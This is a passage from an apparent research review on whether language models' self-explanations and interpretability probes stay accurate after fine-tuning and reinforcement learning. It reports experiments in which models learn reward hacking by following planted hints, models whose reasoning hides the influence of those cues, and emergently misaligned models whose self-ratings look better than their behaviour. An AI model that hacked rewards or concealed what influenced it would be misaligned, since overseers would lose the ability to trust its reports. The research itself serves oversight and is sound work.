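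The information that stale probes were trained to detect was usually still in the model, but the probes were no longer aligned with it. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same texts through both versions of the model, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. In a separate test of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired them all. He counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half the loss, which is a lenient criterion, but the typical recovery was nearly complete. The personal-information probes, for example, returned to an AUC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse.

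He could also predict much of the damage from facts known before the update, such as the layer and how widely the probe separated the two classes. For kinds of update not used to fit the predictor, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average.

Tsatsos found a milder effect. He trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to chat versions and to reasoning models fine-tuned on another model's outputs. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC on the same kind of prompts changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. These results are closer to Duan's than they seem, because Tsatsos trained on XSTest, the prompt set behind the refusal probes that held up in Duan's work. AUC also doesn't measure whether a probe's threshold is well placed. At their default threshold,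 the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38–68% on the reasoning models.

Reinforcement learning can change a model's activations very little or a fair amount. The checkpoints that Tsatsos examined differed little from their base models. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested a probe for facts stated in the prompt as a model underwent reinforcement learning on code. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 71%. Probes retrained at each checkpoint fell to 79%, so about half of the loss remained after retraining.

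Some probes keep working through much longer training. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read activations from every layer of OLMo3-7B and predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. A probe trained on the checkpoint at 200,000 pretraining steps had an AUC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the last one, more than a million steps later. A second probe, a LoRA adapter, fell from 0.67 to 0.57. The researchers conclude that the link between activations and correctness does not depend on particular weights.

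Another of their experiments suggests a less impressive explanation. When they damaged a checkpoint with random noise, its actual score dropped from 50% to 29%, but the probe's predicted score dropped only from 52% to 46%, and the probe's AUC stayed near 0.76. The probe evidently ranks questions by difficulty, and hard questions mostly stay hard. It was much worse at estimating how far this model had declined, which a self-explanation would have to get right.

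### From stale probes to self-explanations

Duan's probes became outdated because fine-tuning adjusted the model's layers together but left the probes' weights, which were outside the model, unchanged. Activation oracles, which read another model's activations, are also outside the model they read. A trained self-explanation skill is inside the model, so the update that moves a feature also changes the weights that read it. An outdated probe is therefore poor evidence that self-explanations have failed.

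Fine-tuning on chat logs rewards good replies but not accurate explanations, so a model's trained self-explanations may not survive it. If the model explains itself with the same machinery that produces its answers, training that keeps the answers coherent should keep the explanations accurate too. If explanation training instead built a separate readout, fine-tuning could change the rest of the model without updating the readout to match, much as it can make a probe trained on the earlier model out of date. Such a readout should survive quantization better than fine-tuning. An outdated probe misreads the current model and does not recover what the earlier model would have computed, so an outdated readout's errors should look more like a lost ability to explain than like accurate descriptions of the earlier model.

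Duan's probes were also tested on an easier task than self-explanation, because his labels describe properties of the prompt, such as whether it contains a phone number. Fine-tuning doesn't change those properties, but it may change the behaviour that a self-explanation describes. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, compared the two kinds of label by moving probes between six models, using a rotation fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences. Probes for properties of the prompt kept 94–99.5% of their above-chance accuracy. For probes that predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, a task similar to the hint question, AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for one type of probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 for another.

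For the sturdier type, they attributed 31% of the loss to the models behaving differently and 69% to the probe's direction no longer fitting. On prompts where the user's opinion was wrong, nearly all the loss came from the difference in behaviour. Two versions of one model should differ less than two separate models do, but both sources of error still apply. Realigning activations can fix only the error from the probe's direction.

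### Using a diff to choose test questions

A random set of prompts may include few where the model's answer changed, and a diff can suggest where to find more. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the GPT-5 agent guessed from the diff that the model recommended extreme options even outside finance. A tester could write multiple-choice questions about careers or travel, each with and without a line saying that the user can take risks, and give them to both versions of the model. The tester can then ask the current model to explain its answers where they changed. Individual features can also suggest prompts. Minder and colleagues found a chat-only feature in Gemma that activates when the user states something false, so a tester could write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether one statement is true.

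Before building questions around a new feature, the tester should check that it comes from the new weights rather than just from a new kind of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes one method. Researchers fine-tune the base model's dictionary in stages, first on the base model with the new data, then on the tuned model with the old data, and finally on the tuned model with the new data. Features that appear only in the last stage probably come from fine-tuning the model.

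A tester without access to a model's internals can compare outputs instead. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model asked to describe the differences between two models performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually gave more abstract descriptions. An abstract description such as "takes more risks" is easy to turn into questions on many topics.

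Questions chosen this way are useful for estimating the follow rate, which depends only on changed cases. But they over-represent the behaviour that changed, which would distort current-model match and earlier-model match, so those two scores need a separate random sample. The random sample also helps catch changes that the diff missed, a real risk after broad chat training, which leaves faint traces.

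## When fine-tuning comes after explanation training

The simplest test of transfer is to train a model to explain itself, stop, train it further on data that contains no explanations, and then ask it for explanations again. A 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues appears to be the first to follow this order. Guo and colleagues credit Binder and colleagues with an earlier version of their question, but they run their other training alongside explanation training rather than after it.

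### GPT-4o after training on Claude's answers

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned their self-predicting GPT-4o for one pass over 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used another model's answers rather than random text to keep the new behaviour sensible and about as complex as the old. They then tested the model on prompts that were not in this training data and on which GPT-4o's answer had changed. The new answers were side effects of the fine-tuning, so the model could not have memorised them from the data.

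All the prompts were ones where the current model behaved differently from the earlier model. On average, the predictions matched the current model 35.4% of the time, the earlier model 21.7% of the time, and neither about 43% of the time. Among the predictions that matched one of the two models, 62% matched the current one (the follow rate). The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

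| Property predicted | GPT-4o: current / earlier | GPT-4: current / earlier | GPT-3.5: current / earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 43.6% / 22.5% | 47.2% / 7.2% | 45.6% / 3.5% |
| Second character | 33.8% / 23.7% | 45.5% / 19.6% | 32.3% / 16.0% |
| Third character | 24.9% / 18.3% | 30.9% / 15.6% | 23.6% / 9.9% |
| Ethical stance | 76.0% / 24.0% | 92.4% / 7.6% | 62.1% / 38.7% |
| Among options | 66.4% / 33.6% | 78.0% / 22.0% | 86.6% / 71.1% |
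| Average of properties | 35.4% / 21.7% | 33.6% / 12.2% | 37.9% / 18.5% |

"Ethical stance" covers, for example, whether the model would pick the wealth-seeking option, and "among options" is whether its answer would be one of two named letters. The averages are well below the mean of the five rows above them, so they evidently include other properties that were harder for the models.

The two yes-or-no properties have the highest scores but provide weaker evidence than the others, because random guessing would match the current model on half the changed cases, and always giving the same answer could match more. For example, if Claude's answers made GPT-4 less wealth-seeking in almost every case, always predicting "no" could produce the 92.4% score. Chance matches are rarer for first words and single characters, where GPT-4o's predictions favoured its current behaviour by 7 to 21 points.

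Binder and colleagues also plot the score from always guessing the most common answer, but don't give its value. Resampling the prompts to make this baseline equal before and after the fine-tuning hardly changed GPT-4o's averages, which were then 36.3% and 21.3%.

The researchers describe the GPT-3.5 result as weak and suspect that the model can't work out its answer and then identify a property of it. The averages alone don't show this weakness, since the gap is 19 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for GPT-4o. If every prompt is a changed case, the two scores on a yes-or-no property can add up to at most 100%. They add up to exactly 100% for GPT-4o and GPT-4, but to 158% for GPT-3.5 on "among options". If the printed numbers are right, at least 58% of those GPT-3.5 prompts were not changed cases, so the GPT-3.5 column is not comparable with the other two.

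An accuracy of 35.4% means that nearly two in three predictions about the changed behaviour were wrong, so no single prediction was reliable. Even before the update, explanation training had only raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% across all held-out tasks. The update may not explain the whole drop from 49.4% to 35.4%, because the changed cases may have been harder to predict even before it. The paper does not give the trained model's accuracy on the same prompts before the update, which would settle this. It also does not score the old predictions against the new behaviour, which would show how many of the correct predictions were luck.

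Low accuracy matters less when comparing the two scores. GPT-4o's predictions matched the current model more often than the earlier one on every property in the table. This is evidence that, at least for short answers, its skill at predicting itself was not tied entirely to the earlier model. For longer answers, there was no skill to transfer, because models trained in the same way could not beat the baseline at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character.

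### Verbalization training before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour much more than 1,000 borrowed answers do. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where it teaches a model reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading. The model's explanations are part of the reasoning it writes before its answer, not replies to a later question. The first stage, verbalization fine-tuning, trains the model to mention any cue in the prompt that sways it.

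1. They give Llama 3.1 8B Instruct exam questions with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a line reporting what a Stanford professor thinks, and find the questions where the cue changes the answer but the reasoning leaves it out.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet takes the reasoning that Llama wrote without the cue and edits it as little as possible, so that it attributes the final answer to the cue.
3. They fine-tune Llama on the edited reasoning. They mix in cases where the cue made no difference, with reasoning that does not mention it.
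4. They then run reinforcement learning in which 90% of the questions carry a cue and the reward goes to the wrong answer it points to. The reward does not depend on what the reasoning mentions.

The researchers used two cues in the first stage and tested on five others. They compared the result with plain reinforcement learning and with a first stage that instead trains the model to ignore cues (consistency training). In the table, "mentioned" is the share of swayed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue's influence, and "undetected" is the share of all answers that the cue swayed without the reasoning acknowledging it.

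| First stage | Mentioned: before → after RL | Undetected: before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

Before reinforcement learning, these cues swayed about 10% of answers. Afterwards they swayed more than 99% in all three arms, so most of the questions were changed cases. In those cases, a correct account of the earlier model's reasoning would have left out the cue, because it had made no difference, but the current model's reasoning nearly always mentioned the cue.

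However, once every answer follows the cue, a model that always mentions the cue is always right. Turpin and colleagues therefore tested checkpoints from earlier in the run, using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of swayed answers that mention the cue and the share of unswayed answers that don't. A model that always mentions the cue scores 50%. Their model scored 68% before reinforcement learning, peaked at 77% during it, and fell to 57% towards the end, when it mentioned the cue almost every time. The 77% is better evidence of transfer than the 94%, because at that point the mentions still depended on whether the cue had swayed the answer. The researchers suspect that the model came to mention the cue indiscriminately because nearly every question in their artificial setting offers a hack, and that a more realistic mixture would not have this effect.

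They also ran a version closer to the GPT-4o experiment. They removed three of the test cues from the reinforcement learning, so that neither stage of training included them. As a side effect of training, the model still came to follow these cues in 72% of cases. Its reasoning mentioned them in 74% of the answers they swayed, although no example had taught it to. The undetected share was 15%, compared with 63% after plain reinforcement learning and 66% after consistency training.

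The explanations lost content during reinforcement learning. After verbalization fine-tuning, the reasoning usually named both the answer the cue suggested and the answer the analysis supported. After reinforcement learning, it more often took the form "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", without indicating what the model would have answered otherwise. A monitor looking for reward hacking can still use such a sentence, but it would not fully answer the question of how the model's answer would change without the hint.

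The rate of mentioning the cue rose from 43% to 94% even though nothing in the reward favoured mentioning it. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model which already writes about cues can more easily learn to exploit them by reasoning about them openly. The mention comes before the answer, so writing that the hint points to C probably makes C more likely, and the reward for C then reinforces the whole text, including the mention. A self-explanation given in a separate conversation would not be reinforced in this way, so these rates are a poor guide to how well the skills that Binder, Guo and their colleagues train would survive the same reinforcement learning.

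### Self-reports without explanation training

Plunkett and colleagues used the opposite order. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose by random weightings, then gave them explanation training, and did not change the models again. They also asked for reports between the two stages. At that point, the weightings that GPT-4o reported correlated at 0.54 with those it was using, and GPT-4o-mini's correlated at 0.50. Reports from the original models, which had not learned the new weightings, correlated with them at only 0.10 and −0.01. Fine-tuning had evidently changed the models' reports before any explanation training, which then raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75.

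Adding a third stage to this design would directly test transfer. The researchers could fine-tune the explanation-trained models on choices made with new random weightings, then check whether the models' reports correlate with the new weightings or the old ones. Because the weightings are random, a model could not guess them from general knowledge, and the new set would be unrelated to the old one.

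Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned their models twice, with no explanation training at any point. They used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model harmful in general. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Then they tried to reverse the effect by fine-tuning the same models on correct trivia answers or secure code.

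At each stage, the researchers measured harm with 320 provocative prompts, such as requests for insults or for help with a crime. They sampled ten responses to each prompt, had GPT-4.1 grade them, and kept only the most harmful one for each prompt. They also asked the models to rate themselves as harmless or harmful in four ways, including a choice between the two words and a numerical score. Both measures run from 0 to 1. Across the 15 models (three originals, six misaligned and six realigned), the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harm was 0.79. The three original models raise this correlation a good deal because they score near zero on both measures. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.66.

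Self-ratings followed the misalignment more closely than the recovery. In the trivia models, average measured harm rose from 0.07 to 0.71, then fell only to 0.43, so realignment reversed 44% of the increase. Self-rated harm rose from 0.02 to 0.62 and fell to 0.14, a reversal of 80%. In the code models, the two averages were much closer. Measured harm fell from 0.39 to 0.24 and self-rated harm from 0.36 to 0.23, but this agreement disappears when the models are separated by size.

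| Training data and model | Measured harm: misaligned → realigned | Self-rated harm: misaligned → realigned |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, GPT-4.1 | 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.00 |
| Trivia, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.26 |
| Trivia, GPT-4.1 nano | 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.17 |
| Code, GPT-4.1 | 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.59 → 0.08 |
| Code, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.31 |
| Code, GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.27 → 0.31 |

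Most of the overstated recovery comes from the two small trivia models. Realignment removed only about a fifth of the nano model's added harm but about four fifths of the rise in its self-rating. The full-size trivia model mostly recovered, and its self-rating of 0.00 was only somewhat too favourable.

The small code models depart from the pattern in other ways. After realignment, the mini model was less harmful but rated itself as more harmful. When misaligned, it had the highest measured harm of the three code models and the lowest self-rating. The nano model's measured harm and self-rating both rose slightly, but the change in measured harm was not statistically significant, so there was no recovery for the self-rating to reflect. The code models' self-ratings may also be less reliable, because they often replied with code or other irrelevant text. For the realigned mini model, the paper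 reports a standard deviation of 0.00 on every trait, perhaps because only one way of asking gave usable answers.

The way harm is measured could produce some of the mismatch. A realigned model that gives a harmful response one time in ten will often give at least one in its ten samples, and that one response determines its score. If the model describes itself as mostly harmless, the description is accurate for its typical behaviour. Comparing self-descriptions with average harm over all ten responses would be fairer, and would show whether the small trivia models described themselves too favourably.

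Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on misaligned data may teach a model to describe itself as misaligned without any introspection. The trivia results fit this suggestion, since a self-description that depended closely on behaviour should not recover so much faster than the behaviour. For anyone using self-ratings to check a repair, a rating that recovers too early is worse than one that recovers too late, because the model can still be provoked into harmful answers after its rating has returned to near normal. It is unknown whether explanation training would reduce this error.

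### Losing the skill

Forgetting is a separate risk from staleness, and researchers have measured it less. Binder and colleagues mention in an appendix that their models lost the ability to predict their own behavior when fine-tuned on more than about 1,000 of Claude's answers. They do not say how many more answers it took or how far accuracy fell. They used an update about one thirtieth the size of the explanation training, so their main result applies to a model changed only slightly. Developers often train on far more data than this after a model has learned a skill.

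The number of training examples cannot be the only factor. Turpin and colleagues ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning before testing their models, with eight responses to each of 256 prompts per step, and the mention rate rose over these roughly 200,000 responses. That training gave the model constant practice in reasoning about cues, whereas training on Claude's answers gave GPT-4o no practice in predicting itself. This difference may matter more than the amount of data, but the experiments also differ in model, task and training method, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

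Ordinary task training is unlikely to provide practice at self-explanation. As a comparison for explanation training, Doi and colleagues fine-tuned some models only on the correct answers to their classification tasks. The accuracy of these models' self-explanations often improved by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and sometimes fell. This suggests that a model can practice a task without getting any better at explaining how it does that task. The result does not measure forgetting, because these models had not been trained to explain themselves in the first place.

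Measuring forgetting properly would require repeating the GPT-4o experiment with fine-tuning sets of several sizes, say 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 of Claude's answers, and scoring predictions on unchanged cases as well as changed ones. Binder and colleagues report only changed cases, where a prediction that matches neither model could result from forgetting or from a difficult prompt. The smallest sets would produce too few changed cases to estimate the follow rate precisely, while the largest might leave too little of the model's self-prediction skill to test. Testing a range of sizes would show whether an intermediate one changes the behaviour substantially while leaving the skill working.

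The obvious remedy is to include some explanation examples in the later training. Early tests by Binder and colleagues suggested that mixing in self-prediction examples reduced the forgetting, though they left this out of the main experiment to keep it simple. But the labels on those examples describe the earlier model, and some become false after the update. Reusing the old labels would take much less work than regenerating them, but it would only help if they preserved the skill without making the explanations describe the earlier model again.

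## When explanation training runs alongside other training

In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues kept training models on fixed explanation labels while the models' behaviour changed, so every explanation in the training data described the earlier model. In most cases where the behaviour had changed, the trained models nevertheless gave the explanation that was true of their current behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. The result reversed without a second part of the training, which kept the model's behaviour close to the earlier model's.

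### The training objective

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,e)\sim E(\mathcal{M}_0)}\big[-\log p_{\mathcal{M}}(e\mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim B(\mathcal{M}_0)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathcal{M}_0}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathcal{M}}(y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here 𝓜₀ is the earlier model, 𝓜 is the model in training, $E(\mathcal{M}_0)$ is the set of correct explanations for the earlier model, and $B(\mathcal{M}_0)$ is the set of its answers to ordinary prompts.

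The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss for explanation training. The question *q* contains a prompt and asks how the answer would change if the cue were removed. The explanation *e* is the one that was true of the earlier model. The term shrinks as the model assigns *e* a higher probability.

The second term penalises changes in behaviour. For an ordinary prompt *x*, the KL divergence measures how far the current model's probabilities for the possible answers have moved from the earlier model's. Suppose the earlier model gave answer A 90% probability and answer B 10%. If the current model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is about 1.76 if the two probabilities have swapped and zero if nothing has changed. The weight λ, which is 1 in the main experiments, sets how much the penalty counts.

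Neither term contains the correct explanations for the current model. A model that satisfied both perfectly would behave like the earlier model and explain that model's behaviour correctly, so there would be no changed cases. In practice, the penalty reduces drift but doesn't stop it. On held-out exam questions, the trained model and the earlier model gave the same pair of answers (one with the hint and one without) only about 80% of the time. These first experiments use no other training data, so the explanation training itself causes the change in behaviour.

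### Three tasks

Guo and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each of three tasks, updating all the weights.

| Task | Cue | Behaviour to explain | Data | Changed cases that went to the current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A line such as "Hint: A" | Which of four answers the model picks | 14,042 MMLU questions | 79% |
| Moral verdicts | A system prompt that frames a Reddit story | Whether the model blames the storyteller | 24,966 stories | 82% |
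| Refusals | A system prompt that gives the user a role | Whether the model refuses or complies | 23,436 training and 2,374 test requests | 63% |

The researchers held out a tenth of the exam questions and stories for testing. For the refusal task, they mixed harmful requests with harmless ones that look dangerous, and had GPT-5 write the roles. For example, the role of a certified sex-education teacher is meant to push the model towards compliance, and the role of a helper in a children's homework programme is meant to push it towards refusal.

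On the exam questions, about 88% of replies matched the current model and 78.5% matched the earlier one. Combined with the 79% figure, this gap implies that about 230 of the roughly 1,400 test replies matched only one of the two models. About 180 of those would have matched the current model, a split that is very unlikely to arise by chance.

The refusal result is weaker. Guo and colleagues point out that the task is harder, because the model must predict a property of a whole free-form response instead of a single letter. Judge errors probably also contribute, since cases wrongly marked as changed would pull the follow rate towards 50%.

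The new copy of Qwen3-8B that Guo and colleagues had trained on the current model's explanations, as a control, also drifted, and its explanations matched its own behaviour better than the behaviour its labels described. They repeated the exam-question experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, and current-model match was higher than earlier-model match for all four. For Qwen3-32B they trained an adapter, because updating every weight would have taken too much compute. These replications cover only the exam questions, so the results for verdicts and refusals come from only one model.

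### Without the penalty

Guo and colleagues then set λ to zero and trained on the explanations alone. The resulting explanations fitted the earlier model better than the current one, which is the pattern a frozen skill would produce. The model's behaviour also changed much more than it had with the penalty. During training on the exam questions, the unpenalised model matched the earlier model's pair of answers about 54% of the time, compared with about 86% for the penalised model.

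Nearly all of this change was in the answers the model gives when the hint is present, and it happened within the first 1,000 training steps. The form of the labels may have caused it. Each label names the answer the model would give without the hint, but follows a prompt that contains the hint. Training on thousands of these pairs could teach the model to write its unhinted answer whenever it sees a hint, which would make the old explanations false.

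Fine-tuning on fixed labels with no penalty is a common form of explanation training, so the reversed result may apply to many existing models. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar problem. After they trained a model on records of its own behaviour, its self-predictions partly described the model as it was before that training.

### When coupling appears

Guo and colleagues propose that coupling depends on how well the labels match the model's current behaviour throughout training. They tested this on the exam questions in several ways.

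The first experiment varied λ over five orders of magnitude. Current-model match overtook earlier-model match at a λ of about 0.005 and stayed ahead at every larger value. Behavioural match rose sharply at the same point. A very weak penalty is therefore enough, at least on this task. But the labels came from the earlier model, so a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour also keeps it close to its labels, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

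Guo and colleagues replaced the fixed labels with correct explanations recomputed for the current model at every training step. They kept a chosen share of these and swapped the rest for random wrong answers. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were correct. At 60% or below, the explanations fitted neither the current model nor the earlier one well. Behavioural match with the earlier model stayed near 50% throughout, so closeness to that model could not explain the difference.

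This experiment is good evidence that a model need not stay close to its starting point. It is weaker evidence about stale labels, because most of the labels were up to date. A model trained on correct explanations of its current behaviour should explain that behaviour better than its past behaviour. The experiment shows how much random error this kind of training can tolerate, but not why explanations move away from labels that never change.

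### Labels from another model

Guo and colleagues next tested labels that had never described the model being trained. They replaced some or all of Qwen3-8B's labels with correct explanations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the penalty still kept Qwen's behaviour close to the original model's. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of questions.

Qwen's behaviour did not move towards Llama's. Behavioural match stayed at about 80% with the original Qwen and 55% with Llama for every mixture of labels. Current-model match fell from 88% with only Qwen labels to 69% with only Llama labels, but the explanations still fitted the trained Qwen better than either original model, even when every label described Llama.

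This seems to conflict with the noise experiment, in which coupling collapsed when 60% of the labels were right. The most likely reason is the difference in learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Guo and colleagues ran the noise experiment at five times their usual rate, because at the usual rate even many wrong labels hardly reduced accuracy. They trained on the Llama labels at the usual rate. They found the 70% threshold with one model, on one task, at an unusually high learning rate, so it is no guide to how stale a label set can safely become.

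Random labels can do less harm than expected. If 60% of the labels are right and the wrong ones are scattered over several alternatives, the right explanation is still the most common label for any given kind of question, so a model that learns the general pattern will mostly give it. The harm comes from fitting individual wrong labels, and a high learning rate probably makes that worse.

It may also matter which questions the labels disagree on. Llama's labels probably match Qwen's on most questions that both models find easy and differ where one model is unsure or more willing to follow a hint. Qwen would then still have reliable labels for a large block of questions, whereas random noise corrupts the labels for every kind of question equally.

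A consistent difference could also do more harm than noise, because a model can learn it. If Llama follows hints on law questions and Qwen ignores them, enough labels could teach Qwen to claim that it follows them. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this happened less than it might have, and they interpret the drop from 88% to 69% as the effect of noise. Li and colleagues had earlier found that models are better at explaining models more similar to themselves, so Llama's peculiarities may have been hard for Qwen to learn. A direct test would compare training on Llama's labels with training on randomly corrupted labels, at the same learning rate and 53% agreement.

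Borrowing labels would save little on exam questions, where each label takes two short runs of the model, and it lowers accuracy by up to 19 points. It would save more where labels are expensive. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, have a strong model edit prompts until it finds what drives an unexpected behaviour, which costs roughly one to two dollars per investigation. But those investigations start from one model's unexpected behaviours, which another model may not share, and Guo and colleagues tested borrowed labels only on hints.

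### Evidence against the hypothesis

Guo and colleagues also report results that their hypothesis does not explain. They trained at six learning rates, from 0.000005 to 0.0001. At the lowest rate there was no coupling. As the rate rose, behaviour drifted further from the labels, which under their hypothesis should have weakened coupling. Instead, the gap between current-model match and earlier-model match widened, because both scores fell but earlier-model match fell faster.

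The gap widened partly because further drift creates more changed cases, which allows a larger gap. Guo and colleagues report the gap instead of the follow rate at each learning rate, which would show whether coupling became stronger. Drift alone can't explain the result, though, because the model without the penalty also drifted a long way and had a negative gap.

The adapter results were also puzzling. With adapters of rank 32 to 80, the gap was absent or slightly negative. It appeared at rank 96 and grew through rank 256, the highest rank tested. Behaviour changed at every rank, though less than with updates to all the weights, so there were changed cases in which coupling could have appeared. The low-rank models stayed reasonably close to their labels but still showed no coupling.

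Low learning rates and low-rank adapters both limit how training can change the model. Coupling may require both enough change in the weights to connect explanations to the parts of the model that produce answers, and a penalty that stops this change from making most of the labels false. Guo and colleagues suggest something similar about high learning rates, and their activation-patching experiments suggest that coupled models use some of the same parts to answer and to explain. Varying rank, learning rate and penalty together would test the idea, but they did not do this.

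In their ICML 2026 abstract, Guo and colleagues wrote that coupling occurs "only when" the labels stay sufficiently similar to the model's behaviour. The full paper's abstract omits "only", and they now call their account incomplete.

The adapter result is the most relevant of these for anyone who wants to use the method. Guo and colleagues' evidence suggests that adding the penalty to a small adapter may not be enough to make explanations follow the current model. Many projects use adapters below rank 96 to save memory. Plunkett, Binder and others trained models through commercial fine-tuning services, where the developer may not control the rank.

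### Behaviour the labels never covered

The changes in behaviour described so far were by-products of explanation training. Guo and colleagues next mixed in other data, with answers but no explanations, to test whether the model's explanations would extend to what it learned from that data.

Guo and colleagues began with invented science questions, which they call Jabberwocky. One asks which "microphase label" a fictional "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen", with four made-up words as options. No model could have learned the answer in earlier training. They trained the model on answers to one set of these questions and, separately, on explanations for the ordinary exam questions. They then asked the model how its answers to the invented questions would change without a hint.

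The model's explanations were correct for 90.5% of the invented questions whose answers it had learned, and for 79.8% of other invented questions that appeared nowhere in its training. A model with explanation training but no Jabberwocky data could predict the new model's answers only at chance level. The explanations for ordinary exam questions still matched the current model better than they matched the earlier one.

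The 90.5% result shows that explanation training on one set of questions can extend to another without new labels. It is less clear evidence of self-knowledge, because the training data contained the answers. The model could say what it would answer without the hint by recalling the taught answer, and another model that had learned the same answers might do equally well.

The model had no taught answers to recall on the unseen questions, but the 79.8% still needs careful reading because the model follows the hint when it has nothing else to go on. The hint is a random letter, so about a quarter of the time it matches the letter the model would have picked anyway. In the other cases, removing the hint changes the answer. The model therefore only has to work out which letter it would have chosen alone and check whether the hint is the same, without judging whether the hint will sway it.

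The score is still hard to reach by guessing, because the model's unhinted answers are spread almost evenly over the four letters. A model that always claimed its answer would change, and guessed one of the three letters other than the hint, would be right about 25% of the time. So the score is strong evidence that the model can work out its own unhinted answer with the hint in the prompt, but weak evidence that it understands a new pattern of influence.

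The original Qwen is a poor comparison here because its errors came largely from handling the format incorrectly and repeating the hint. Given a few worked examples, it named the right unhinted letter only 23.8% of the time.

### Ordinary training data

The invented questions gave the model new behaviour in a new setting, but Guo and colleagues also mixed in ordinary training data that changed how the model handled the original tasks. With the exam questions, they trained one model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and another on conversations that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer. Earlier research had linked this warmer style to more sycophancy. With the refusal task, they used FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and a set of harmful requests with blunt refusals.

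All four mixtures changed the model's behaviour on the original task despite the penalty. In every case, the explanations fitted the current model better than the earlier one. They also described the current model's behaviour better than explanations from a model given only the explanation training did, so the mixed-in data had changed the explanations as well as the answers.

The warm conversations come closest to the use Guo and colleagues have in mind. Training a chatbot to be friendlier may also make it more willing to agree with users' mistakes, and the developer will have written no explanation labels for that side effect. If the chatbot's explanations still match its behaviour after this training, asking it about hints could reveal the change, but it would reveal only changes in the kind of influence that the labels cover.

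The combined training mostly preserved the models' general ability. Guo and colleagues tested two of the four models on standard benchmarks, and most scores stayed within about two points of the original Qwen's. The exceptions were mainly in the model trained on refusals and web pages, which lost almost seven points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and about five on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

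### Applying the method to later updates

In all these experiments, the explanation examples and the other data were in the same training run, so explanation training continued until the end, with the penalty in place. The results therefore don't show that a model keeps its explanation skill if that training ends and a developer then trains it on chat logs alone, as Binder and colleagues did with Claude's answers. They do suggest adding the old explanation examples, unchanged, and a penalty on changes in behaviour to such an update. Nobody appears to have tried this on a model that had already completed its explanation training.

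The penalty would conflict with an update meant to change the behaviour in question. If a developer wanted a model to stop following hints, the update would train it to ignore them while the penalty pulled it back towards following them. A weak penalty might leave room for the intended change, since a λ of 0.005 was enough for coupling. But a successful update would also make a large share of the old labels false. Guo and colleagues did not test this conflict, because the changes in their four mixtures were side effects.

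The method also needs behaviour that varies, so it is of little use for refusals and other behaviour that safety training has made nearly constant. Each model learned only one task with a fixed question and answer format, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether training on one kind of behaviour would help a model explain another. Karvonen and colleagues consider hint tasks very narrow because the researcher already knows which part of the prompt might matter and which behaviour it might affect. They cite a method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tasks but by only 2 on more general benchmark questions. Karvonen and colleagues' own training on thousands of varied prompt edits did carry over to hint tasks, but they did not test whether the resulting explanations still matched the model's behaviour after later changes to the model.

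### Keeping behaviour still

A developer could instead try to keep the old labels accurate by limiting how much the model changes. Karvonen and colleagues added a KL penalty on general chat data when they trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits. With the penalty, training changed the model only about as much as storing its weights at 4-bit precision would. The penalty didn't improve the model's predictions. This didn't surprise the researchers, because they had found no sign of privileged access.

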